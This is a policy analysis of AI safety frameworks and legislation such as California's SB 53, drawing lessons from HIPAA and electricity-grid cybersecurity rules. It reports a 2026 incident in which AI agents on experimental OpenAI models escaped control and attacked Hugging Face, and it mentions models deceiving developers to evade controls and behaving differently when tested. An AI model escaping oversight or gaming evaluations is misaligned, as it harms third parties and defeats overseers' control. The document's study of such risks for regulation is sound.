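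The Justice Department can still sue a state. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds. That law is mainly about discrimination in automated decisions, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect a law on safety frameworks.

SB 53 has survived so far. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, were still advising California on how to implement it. The statute does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports instead if that standard is about as strict or stricter.

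### The first disputes

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known as of early December 2026. The first prominent accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said this was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation and told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

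It is hard to prove that a company has broken its own framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lists only "potential" safeguards, so anyone alleging a breach has to establish which safeguards the framework required and then show that one was missing.

A much more serious incident followed in July. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

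California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November.

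Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

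The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other statutes, so the case could still involve SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake.

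The definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. If a model attacks another company's computers, but nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, the developer generally does not have to report it. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators wanted to avoid making companies report minor faults, but they set the threshold so high that a company could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to tell the state.

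A company must follow its framework regardless of how much damage a violation would cause. The framework has to cover internal use, including models that get around oversight. For example, if OpenAI had promised to keep experimental models off the public internet, breaking that promise would have violated SB 53 even if no one had been harmed.

The remedies may also have influenced the choice of laws. SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the lawsuit also asks for court orders, which OCR had wanted to use against hospitals.

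### Proving a breach of "appropriate safeguards"

The wording of a framework matters a great deal. Suppose a company's framework promises, "If we determine that a model has reached our biological weapons threshold, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release." The company releases a model with a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons. In the company's own tests, the filter stopped 70 per cent of attempts to get around it. The Attorney General considers this far too low and sues.

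The state first has to prove that the promise applied. If the company never "determined" that its model had reached the threshold, it can argue that the promise never took effect, however dangerous the model was. The state then has to prove that the safeguards were not appropriate. The company will answer that it also monitored accounts and banned suspicious users, and it will call an expert who thinks this was enough. The state can call an expert who disagrees, but the framework contains no figure for the judge to apply.

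HHS lost the M.D. Anderson case partly because it had not specified how well "a mechanism" for encryption had to work. California would be in a somewhat better position under SB 53 because the company chose the unclear words. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally. The state would have a good chance of winning if the company had used no safeguards, or if its own staff had written that the filter was inadequate. OCR's successful encryption cases relied on internal documents of that kind.

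Different wording would make the case much easier:

| Part of the promise | Hard to prove | Easier to prove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "If we determine that a model has reached the threshold" | "If a model scores above 60 per cent on test A, or we have not run test A" | Test records |
| What the company will do | "Apply appropriate safeguards" | "Use a filter that blocks at least 99 per cent of the attempts in test B, as measured by an outside laboratory" | The laboratory's results |
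| By when | "Before release" | "Before anyone outside the company can use the model" | Access logs |
| What happens if the safeguard fails | "Reassess the risk" | "Withdraw access within 48 hours" | Access logs |

With the second version, the state could win by showing that the model scored 65 per cent on test A and that its filter blocked only 70 per cent of the attempts in test B. It would not need to prove that the release was dangerous.

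A provable promise may still be a poor one. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company could also tune its filter to pass test B while leaving it weak against other methods. It would then resemble the hospitals that acquired security technology without making it part of their daily work.

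A company could keep some flexibility by promising to use either the filter or another safeguard that an outside evaluator has confirmed in writing to be at least as effective. Such a promise is close to an addressable specification. The state could still check whether the confirmation existed on the day of release.

### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. Suppose two companies use identical filters that block 97 per cent of attempts, but one promised 99 per cent and the other promised "appropriate safeguards". The first has broken SB 53, and the second almost certainly hasn't, although their models are equally safe. A lawyer would probably advise the first company to copy the second's wording, which it could do by publishing a justification within 30 days.

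It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has already led companies to write vaguer frameworks. Anthropic removed its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons. Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their wording in 2025, before the law applied, so companies evidently have reasons to write vaguely even without a legal penalty. The maximum penalty of $1 million is probably too small to change what a large developer writes, though the embarrassment of losing to the state in court may matter more. If legislators raised the penalty without also requiring clearer promises, they would give companies a stronger incentive to write vaguely.

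One possible remedy is to require more specific content. California requires companies to address ten topics, so a company cannot leave out thresholds or internal use. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and "We apply appropriate safeguards" might be enough to comply. In New York, the attorney general could argue that such a sentence is not "in detail", and the new office could issue rules explaining what detail means. The EU code calls for measurable tiers, which would deal with the first row of the table above but not the second.

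Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But SB 53 gives no state body general power to write rules about what frameworks contain. Officials can publish guidance or bring a test case, though they would need the legislature to set firmer requirements.

Supporters of these laws can also reply that publication discourages vague promises, because researchers can compare frameworks and journalists can ask why one company gives a number and another doesn't. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored so poorly were already public, so publication alone had not made them specific.

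The new duties to publish facts about each model may do more. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. When it releases a model, even a company with a vague framework has to summarise its tests and the other steps it took. If it reports that its filter blocked 99 per cent of attempts when it knew the figure was 70, the state can prove a violation without defining "appropriate".

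The state would still have to find out about the 70 per cent. Unlike a breach of patient records, a weak filter may not cause an event the company has to report, so employees could be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Companies can redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

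Outside audits would make the state less dependent on employees. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. A California State Assembly committee explained in its analysis of the bill that the delay would give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left the audit requirement out of the final law. A company now has to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose to what extent they helped test each model, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor.

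An auditor would have some of the same trouble as a court in deciding whether safeguards were "appropriate". But an auditor could report, before anything went wrong, that a promise was too vague to check. If the law required companies to publish that finding, they would have at least some reason to avoid vague promises.

California may soon change its rules again. At the start of December 2026, Bonta and a state senator announced a bill to strengthen state controls on AI and impose "speed limits" on its development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). If the bill passes, companies could face limits they did not write.

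## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The proposed California bill would set limits for AI companies instead of leaving companies to set their own. One reason to do this is that health organisations seem to have used a similar freedom badly. The argument has five premises:

1. Many health organisations treated their discretion over safeguards as permission to do nothing.
2. Patients' data was less safe as a result.
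3. Mandatory wording would have protected the data better.
4. Frontier safety frameworks leave AI companies similar discretion.
5. Health care and frontier AI are alike in the ways that matter.

If all five are true, AI companies' safety commitments should probably be mandatory too.

HHS reports from its investigations that organisations misread the rule, but nobody has measured how many did. The misreading probably did some harm, though breaches also rose for reasons unrelated to the rule's wording. Mandatory wording might have helped with a specific measure such as encryption, but most of the organisations OCR audited failed at the risk analysis, which was already mandatory.

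### Two kinds of discretion

AI companies write their own promises, so they have even more discretion than hospitals, but they seem poorly prepared to use it. In an AI framework, the nearest equivalent to a hospital's risk analysis is a commitment to look for new risks and define how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve frameworks a zero for looking for unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check.

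But the reasons for discretion differ. HHS gave hospitals a choice mainly because they varied in size, equipment and risk. AI companies want flexibility largely because nobody is sure which safeguards will work. A regulator can handle unusual hospitals by listing exceptions, as HHS proposed for old medical devices, but exceptions are less useful when nobody knows what the general rule should be.

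Stelling and colleagues make a related distinction between using a framework to help a company learn how to manage risk and using it to let outsiders hold the company to account. Flexible wording may suit the first use, but it makes the second much harder. So the fourth premise is true of how much discretion companies have, but some of that discretion is better justified than a hospital's choice not to encrypt its laptops.

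### Twenty companies and 1.8 million organisations

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) counts 822,600 establishments of health plans, clearinghouses and providers covered by the Security Rule, about 77 per cent of them small or medium-sized, and roughly a million business associates. OCR had 91 investigators in 2023, or one for every 20,000 regulated entities, and they also handled civil rights complaints. If the same 91 people supervised the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, each company would have four or five investigators.

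Because there are few AI companies to oversee, a regulator could check every company's safeguards without waiting for an accident, which strengthens the case for mandates. But discretion would also work better, because the regulator could read every company's reasons for declining a safeguard and reject the bad ones, which OCR cannot do for every clinic. The small number of companies is therefore a better argument for close supervision than for identical rules.

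### Safeguards that nobody has perfected

A regulator that requires encryption knows roughly what it will get, because the technology is mature, most software includes it, and an inspector can check whether a laptop has it turned on.

AI safeguards are less dependable. Stelling and colleagues combined companies' best commitments into a hypothetical framework, which would score 75 per cent on governance, including board oversight and audits, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. The median scores for the companies' actual frameworks were 20 and 17 per cent. These scores suggest that companies have neglected governance practices that banks and airlines already use, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, and here the frameworks mostly described research plans.

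A more basic problem with testing, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. Someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to a tool that makes it more capable. Recent AI models can also often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, since they can count centrifuges and measure uranium.

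All this weakens the case for writing particular tests or filters into law. A company could pass a mandatory test that missed the real danger, and then stop looking for it. But the company's own judgment relies on the same imperfect tests, so their weakness is no reason to trust the company instead. The case for requiring audits and protection of model weights is stronger, since companies can borrow those methods from other industries.

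HHS had some reason to make encryption addressable in 2003, but it kept the label long after encryption became cheap and easy. Legislators who give AI companies discretion because the science is unsettled could make the same mistake.

### Learning from accidents

Health organisations reported 64,592 breaches in 2022, according to HHS, and 626 of them affected at least 500 people. These reports don't reveal everything, but they show officials which safeguards fail and whether attackers are changing their methods.

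AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries improved their safety by learning from accidents. This may not work if an early accident is irreversible or global, such as the release of a biological weapon that a model helped to design. This difference strengthens the case for mandates, because legislators would have to require precautions before they had good evidence of which ones were necessary. It also makes mandates harder to evaluate, because a company that goes five years without a catastrophe may have excellent safeguards or may have been lucky.

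The contrast with health care is only partial. In 2021 an attack on a supplier's cloud systems disrupted radiotherapy for cancer patients, a harm that is harder to put right than the theft of an insurance number. Health breaches can also go unnoticed for a long time. HHS describes an organisation that had an intruder in its network for 20 months and found out only when ransomware encrypted its files.

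Frequent breaches did not bring quick reform. HHS received more than 60,000 breach reports a year from 2018 to 2022 but did not propose to end the addressable category until the end of 2024. Legislators who wait for a similar number of AI incidents may still take a long time to act after the evidence is clear.

### Who can afford the safeguards

Many health providers can argue that they cannot afford a mandate. In December 2025 a coalition of more than 100 health care organisations asked HHS to withdraw its proposal. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), they cited the compliance burden and a conflict with the government's deregulatory policy. Some of that burden would fall on clinics with a handful of staff.

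Large AI developers cannot make the same argument. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million. This strengthens the case for mandates, as does M.D. Anderson's delay in adopting encryption, which suggests that an organisation may spend its money on something else even when it can afford a safeguard.

However, safety rules can have drawbacks besides their expense. A hospital that encrypts its laptops can treat the same patients the next day, but an AI company that has to delay a model may lose customers to a competitor, which matters even to a wealthy company. The public may also have to wait for a useful product. A rule that can stop a release therefore needs a better justification than one that requires an audit.

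### Rules that change too slowly

HHS rarely revises the Security Rule. Even if it worked much faster, it could not change the same standard or specification more than once every 12 months.

That limit could be a serious problem for AI. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it again in July. A regulator with HHS's limit would have had to leave the April version in force until the following spring, even if everyone agreed that it was unclear. Rapid change therefore weakens the case for putting technical details in a regulation much more than it weakens the case for lasting duties, such as reporting incidents or letting auditors in.

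A regulator can also approve some changes in advance. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for how its device may change after approval, and then needs a new review only for changes outside the plan. An AI regulator could similarly let a company replace a test with a harder one immediately, but require approval before the company dropped a safeguard. The agency has mostly used this approach for narrow systems, such as programs that read scans. It had not authorised any generative AI devices when Rost wrote, so nobody knows how well the approach would work for a model that can do thousands of tasks.

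### Too little competition, or too much

Hospitals and AI companies may neglect safety for opposite reasons. A hospital often faces little competition, so it may lose few patients over weak security. An AI company may lose customers to competitors if safety work delays its model's release.

Suppose two AI companies could each spend two months on extra tests, and each values the added safety at $200 million. If only one runs the tests, it loses $500 million in sales to the other.

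| | Competitor tests | Competitor doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | Gains $200 million | Loses $300 million |
| Company doesn't test | Gains $500 million | No change |

Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its competitor does, so neither company tests, although both would be $200 million better off if both did. A law requiring both to test would solve the problem, and the companies might welcome it. Hospitals don't have this problem with encryption, because a hospital that encrypts its laptops does not lose patients to one that doesn't. Competition is therefore a stronger reason for mandates in AI than in health care.

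But the law has to bind the important competitors. In the example, a law that covered only one company would cost it $300 million and leave the other free to skip the tests. An American state might be able to regulate Chinese developers' business within its borders, but it would struggle to inspect their laboratories. How much this matters depends on how close foreign developers are to matching the leading American ones.

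### How much work the comparison does

Most of these differences favour mandates for AI, at least for audits, security and incident reports. They also make hospitals' record under the flexible rules less important to the argument, because competition between developers and the danger of irreversible harm would be reasons to regulate AI even if every hospital had used its discretion perfectly.

Health care offers narrower lessons. Its experience suggests that organisations often judge their own safeguards badly, even when they have had years to learn how, and that a legal duty to judge carefully won't fix this unless somebody checks. Both lessons could apply to AI companies despite the differences in wealth and technology, and neither depends on the word "addressable" having caused the breaches.

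### If binding rules failed, can voluntary ones work?

Many health organisations neglected security even though OCR could fine them for it. AI companies with purely voluntary frameworks face no such penalty, so it seems reasonable to expect them to do worse.

Rost offers some support for this. He compared six arrangements for governing technology, five of them for AI, on six criteria drawn from political theory. AI companies' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four criteria, including accountability. He rated US regulation of AI-enabled medical devices strong on accountability because the regulator can review evidence before approval and order a recall afterwards.

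But this is one person's rating, and Rost acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of voluntary rules from that of more capable AI in his cases. The voluntary arrangements also failed on accountability largely because no outside body could impose consequences. That is true of voluntary commitments almost by definition, and it does not show whether companies keep their promises.

The argument also assumes that hospitals and AI companies would behave alike under the same rules, but they may not. A hospital has to follow the Security Rule whether or not its managers care about security, whereas at least some AI companies wrote frameworks because their leaders were worried about the risks. Those companies might take their own promises more seriously than a hospital takes a federal regulation.

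### Promises that companies write themselves

Defenders of voluntary commitments could go further and say that AI companies have two advantages over hospitals. The companies chose their promises, whereas the federal government imposed the security rule on hospitals. They also made those promises in public, and a hospital can keep its reasons for declining a safeguard private.

*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, by Malesky and Taussig, reports an experiment in Vietnam that tested something similar to the first advantage. The researchers randomly divided 1,200 firms that would have to follow a new regulation on hazardous chemicals into three groups. One group received information about the draft and an invitation to comment on it, another received only the information, and a comparison group learned about the consultation programme in general.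 About a year later, safety experts offered to inspect the factories.

J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam* reports that compliance averaged 40.9 per cent among firms that had the chance to comment on a rule and 35.4 per cent in the comparison group. Giving firms information alone made no difference to compliance. Firms did not need to influence the rule to comply more, since 72 per cent of those invited to comment said nothing clear or substantial enough to change it. Malesky and Taussig think being consulted made firms see the government as a more legitimate regulator.

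The effect was modest, and the result holds only on the assumption that firms that refused an inspection were at most half as likely to comply as firms that let inspectors in. Because the regulation was binding and the government wrote it, the experiment is better evidence for consulting companies about a mandate than for leaving them to regulate themselves.

Health organisations also had a say in their rule. HHS created the addressable category largely in response to their comments, although most small clinics probably never sent any.

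A study of American factories offers some evidence for the second advantage, public scrutiny. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep a commitment to regulate themselves if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. They were also more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were less likely to keep it.

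This only partly helps the defenders, because the facilities already had to obey a binding law and regulators were watching them. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists could provide "another set of eyeballs". That is plausible, but activists cannot demand to see a company's test results or enter its offices.

AI companies' record fits the idea that scrutiny works best on what the public can see. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include some of the industry's most closely watched companies, had the six highest scores when Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments. Each scored at least 60 per cent. The study counted only what companies disclosed, so these six may have scored higher because they had more staff to write public documents. But across all sixteen companies, scores were lowest for protecting model weights, which outsiders can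 hardly observe. Similarly, health organisations did far better in OCR's audits at posting privacy notices online than at analysing risks.

So companies may well keep a promise to publish a framework or a safety report better than a reluctant clinic follows a regulation. There is much less reason to expect this of promises about internal security or unreleased models, where a failure could stay hidden. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement, but their findings suggest that inspection and voluntary commitments can work together. SB 53 backs companies' promises with penalties but not routine inspections.

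## When a voluntary commitment should become mandatory

Legislators could turn some of the AI companies' safety commitments into law much more easily than others. A rule that requires companies to report incidents is easy to write, but one that requires them to stop developing a dangerous model is much harder, though it may matter far more.

For each commitment, legislators have to decide whether to require companies to address the risk and how precisely to specify the measures they must take. In 2003, HHS made access control mandatory but left encryption to each organisation's judgment. A law can therefore require companies to address a risk long before it specifies how.

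### Rules, principles and plans

Legal scholars usually discuss how precise a law should be as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, or principle. ("Principle" is clearer here because the Security Rule uses "standard" in its own way.) Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while companies and courts work out what a principle requires case by case. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, so it is worth writing when many people face the same decision.

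By that reasoning, health care needed detailed rules more than AI does. If each of the 1.8 million regulated entities spent two hours deciding whether encryption was reasonable, that would total 3.6 million hours on a question HHS could have answered once. If twenty AI companies each spent 1,000 hours on a similar question, the total would be 20,000 hours. Because detailed AI rules would save little time, the case for them has to rest on companies' conflicting interests and the possible harm.

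In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described another option, *management-based regulation*. The regulator requires a company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, but does not choose the safeguards. This suits industries in which companies differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure results. The Security Rule's risk analysis and California's duty to write and follow a safety framework both work this way. But a company can produce a worthless plan, as many health organisations did, and the problem will go unnoticed until someone reads the plan.

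*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to frontier AI. It proposes starting with broad legal duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and making them more specific as good practices emerge. In the meantime, regulators and independent experts would supervise developers closely, perhaps with officials based permanently in the companies' offices. Governments would urgently hire people who can judge whether a company has a sound argument that its model is safe.

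The proposal assumes that a regulator can judge a company's safety practices more easily than it can design them. That is plausible for a handful of developers, though OCR never had the staff to judge practices across health care. Legislators also have to introduce the supervision together with the broad duties, because postponing it would recreate HIPAA's addressable category.

Schuett and colleagues concede that companies' conflicting interests are not a clear reason to prefer either principles or rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may also look for loopholes in a rule.

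### Six tests for hardening

The theory and the health record suggest six questions to ask before making a commitment mandatory:

1. Do experts understand the safeguard well enough to specify what works?
2. Can an inspector tell whether a company is using it?
3. Are companies treating their discretion as permission to do nothing?
4. Could a failure cause severe or irreversible harm?
5. Can the companies afford the safeguard?
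6. Does somebody have the staff and legal power to enforce the duty?

A commitment can become mandatory without a clear yes to all six questions. If experts don't yet know which safeguard works, legislators can still impose a general duty and require companies to show how they are meeting it. If nobody can enforce the duty, legislators should fund a regulator when they pass the law. Otherwise the law may achieve as little as the mandatory risk analysis did in most of the organisations OCR audited.

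Encryption of health data now passes the first five tests. It is mature, cheap and easy to check, HHS believes organisations have misread how much discretion they have over using it, and nobody can take back stolen records. OCR's small staff is the main reason to doubt that a mandate would work.

HHS has suggested asking whether a control has become "sufficiently ubiquitous" that refusing to use it would be unreasonable. This test is a shortcut because wide use is good evidence that a safeguard works, that suppliers sell it and that most organisations can afford it.

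Widespread use of a safeguard is a good reason to make it mandatory, but rare use is not a good reason to leave it voluntary. A safeguard may be rare because the whole industry has neglected it, and each company could then excuse its own neglect by pointing to the others. If most AI companies protect their model weights as poorly as Wang and colleagues' scores suggest, the fact that poor protection is common would not justify letting it continue.

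### How electricity companies lost their discretion

The US electricity industry is a second case for these tests. It had a voluntary cybersecurity standard from 2003 until 2006. Under a newer system of mandatory standards, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the requirements and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In January 2008 FERC approved eight standards for protecting the computers that help run the grid. Its order, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), usually called Order 706, also directed NERC to remove two phrases from the standards.

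The first was "reasonable business judgment", which companies were supposed to apply when interpreting all eight standards. NERC's guidance explained that courts generally shouldn't replace a company's judgment with their own except in extreme circumstances. In corporate law, such circumstances usually mean fraud, bad faith or gross negligence. FERC thought this test suited disputes between managers and shareholders but not the security of a shared grid, where an attack on one company could affect all the others.

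The other phrase was "acceptance of risk". Some requirements let a company skip the specified measure if it documented either compensating measures or its acceptance of the risk. FERC called the phrase "an uncontrolled exception from compliance". A company that merely accepted the risk was much like a hospital that adopts neither an addressable safeguard nor an alternative, except that the hospital must find both unreasonable.

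About 70 organisations and individuals commented. NERC itself agreed that both phrases should go, but several companies defended them. Tampa Electric feared it would have to buy expensive controls that added no security. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, said the industry had wanted flexibility over how to comply, not whether to. HHS drew almost the same distinction in 2025 when it proposed to end the addressable category.

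FERC replied that even without either phrase, the standards were general enough to leave companies plenty of choice, and that companies could still consider cost. It took more seriously the practical objection that much of the equipment in power plants and substations predated modern cybersecurity, and that replacing it all early would be wasteful. A badly tested software patch could also cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

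FERC therefore kept a third phrase, "technical feasibility", as the basis for exceptions to particular requirements. It told NERC to interpret the phrase narrowly, without reference to business judgment, but to include safety and operational problems. A company using the exception would have to:

- adopt other measures that gave comparable security;
- plan how to end the exception, normally by a fixed date;
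- get a senior manager's approval;
- notify the regional body that enforces the standards;
- defend the exception in an audit.

FERC first proposed that companies get each exception approved in advance. The industry objected that regulators lacked the expertise, that approval would cause delays, and that attackers might get a central file of weaknesses. FERC compromised by asking for a notice at the start and leaving the full evaluation to auditors, who could examine sensitive details on site. Companies with the most exceptions would generally be audited first. NERC would also report to FERC every year on the industry's use of exceptions, without identifying particular weaknesses.

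NERC removed the two phrases in a second version of the standards, which FERC approved in September 2009. The other changes took much longer. In 2012 the standards still did not fully comply with Order 706, so FERC set a deadline of 31 March 2013 and demanded quarterly progress reports.

The drafters were also removing companies' discretion to decide which of their equipment was critical. Under the original standards, each company made that decision using its own risk assessment, and FERC had ordered outside review of the resulting lists. NERC's *Project 2008-06 Cyber Security Order 706* (2012) describes a draft that went further and classified systems by fixed thresholds for their impact on the grid. An AI company has similar discretion over which rules apply to it when it decides for itself whether its model has reached a capability threshold.

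Exceptions were still in use many years after the deadline. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) covers the year to June 2024, more than sixteen years after Order 706. To simplify the process, NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to replace "technical feasibility" with "per system capability" in nine requirements and add the new phrase to six others, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). A company would keep its reasons on file for an auditor instead of reporting them, much as a hospital does now.

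In its 2025 response, FERC sympathised with the wish to reduce paperwork but worried that companies would grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone. It approved the standards in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, but still treated "oversight, consistency, and alternative mitigation" as fundamental needs when a company uses the exception (FERC (2026)). So discretion can return to a mandatory system, partly because supervising exceptions is tedious for everyone involved.

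The electricity case suggests changing how the third test works. FERC acted before the first compliance audits, so it had no audit record of companies abusing their discretion. It relied on the wording of the phrases and on the danger that one company's bad decision would hurt others. Evidence of abuse therefore strengthens the case for making a commitment mandatory, but legislators needn't wait for it when outsiders would suffer much of the harm.

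FERC's orders also support making a duty mandatory while experts are still learning how to meet it. FERC described cybersecurity as a new and rapidly developing field, yet it made the standards mandatory and let companies choose among methods. The orders don't measure whether the grid became safer, so they are better evidence that a regulator can control companies' discretion than that doing so prevents attacks.

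### Verdicts on five AI commitments

| Commitment | Make mandatory now | Leave flexible for now |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Basic security controls | Defences against the most capable states |
| Incident reporting | Deadlines and a broad definition of an incident | Very little |
| Pre-release testing | Testing for named dangers | The choice of tests |
| Outside review | Checks on security and on whether a company follows its framework | Certifying that a model is safe |
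| Halting at a threshold | A regulator's power to order a halt | One capability threshold for every company |

The case for requiring developers to protect model weights is strong. A developer can't get stolen weights back, and an inspector with access could check security that the public can't see. Schuett and colleagues think regulators could write moderately specific requirements by drawing on national security experts, who know more than many companies about attacks by foreign states. They are less sure about attacks that exploit features unique to AI systems, because that field is young.

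The law should require developers to restrict and log access to model weights, encrypt them in storage, and hire outside experts to try to steal them. Large developers can afford this. It would be premature to require every company to withstand the best-funded state attackers, since even Anthropic still treats that as a research problem. Legislators could instead require a plan and a date for reaching that level. The duty would have to exclude weights that a developer has deliberately published, since anyone can already download them. The law on thresholds should address whether a company may publish a dangerous model's weights.

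Incident reporting comes closest to passing all six tests. Governments know roughly what information they need, writing a report costs little, and companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet. California, New York and the EU already require some reports, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which incidents count. California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A better definition would include any case where a developer loses control of a model and it then enters someone else's systems, even if the damage is small.

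With so few companies, a broad definition seems unlikely to produce more trivial reports than officials can handle, though companies may object that it would. Officials could also sort reports by severity. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines that divide AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. A regulator could ask for a detailed account of the worst incidents within days and a short form for the rest.

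Experts agree much more about whether to test models than about how. In a survey cited by Schuett and colleagues, 98 per cent of 51 experts on AI safety and governance agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities. But in 2024 Schuett and colleagues described such testing as "currently more art than science". The result depends on how hard the testers work to draw out a model's abilities, for example by giving it tools or extra training. The best method differs between models, and a model's developer usually knows it best.

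The law should therefore require tests for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for loss of control, but let companies choose the tests, subject to review. A company that hasn't run a test, or whose results can't rule out a danger, should be strictly required to apply the safeguards for a dangerous model, as several companies did in 2025. The duty should also apply before extensive internal use, since OpenAI's escaped agents came from experimental models that the public could not use.

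A government can write more detailed tests where it knows what it wants to measure. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Chinese standard from 2025 sets criteria for testing models against 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and unsafe content. But China's measures mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes. They show that regulators are willing to set numerical limits for AI, but not that anyone knows the right limit for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

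Outside review should become mandatory soon, because the other duties depend on somebody checking that companies meet them. A reviewer can verify whether a company ran its tests, restricted access to its weights and followed its own framework. Auditors do similar work in other industries, and large developers can afford it. Qualified reviewers are still scarce, but a firm starting date would encourage people to build an auditing industry, which wouldn't need to be large to cover twenty companies.

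The regulator should choose the reviewer, or at least approve the choice, because a reviewer that hopes the company will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. The law should not yet require reviewers to certify that a model is safe, because they would have to rely on the same uncertain tests as the company, and the company could then use the certificate to deflect blame.

Halting at a threshold is the hardest case, where the potential harm is greatest but so are the cost and the uncertainty. For now, Schuett and colleagues would keep the legal duty to have a scaling policy in general terms, because the risks are poorly understood, the thresholds are new, good testing practice doesn't exist yet, and experts disagree about which safeguards would be enough.

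Suppose a two-month halt would cost a company and its customers $1 billion, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. The halt is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone worried about AI will think a halt easily meets that threshold, while a sceptic may doubt that the model poses even that much danger, and present tests can't settle the disagreement.

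Waiting for perfect tests would still be reckless if the harm may be irreversible. Legislators could let a regulator order a halt when it has good evidence of danger. If a company reaches its own threshold without the promised safeguards, the law could also require it to stop until the regulator accepts its reasons for continuing. The regulator would also need the power to reject unreasonably high thresholds.

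Lawmakers could impose a waiting period, like the one Amodei has proposed for significantly more powerful models, before they impose a general duty to halt. They would have to define "significantly", but inspectors would then mostly need to check dates.

### Ways to limit discretion

Legislators can control discretion in several ways without abolishing it everywhere.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
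|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Every company adopts the safeguard | The requirement may become outdated |
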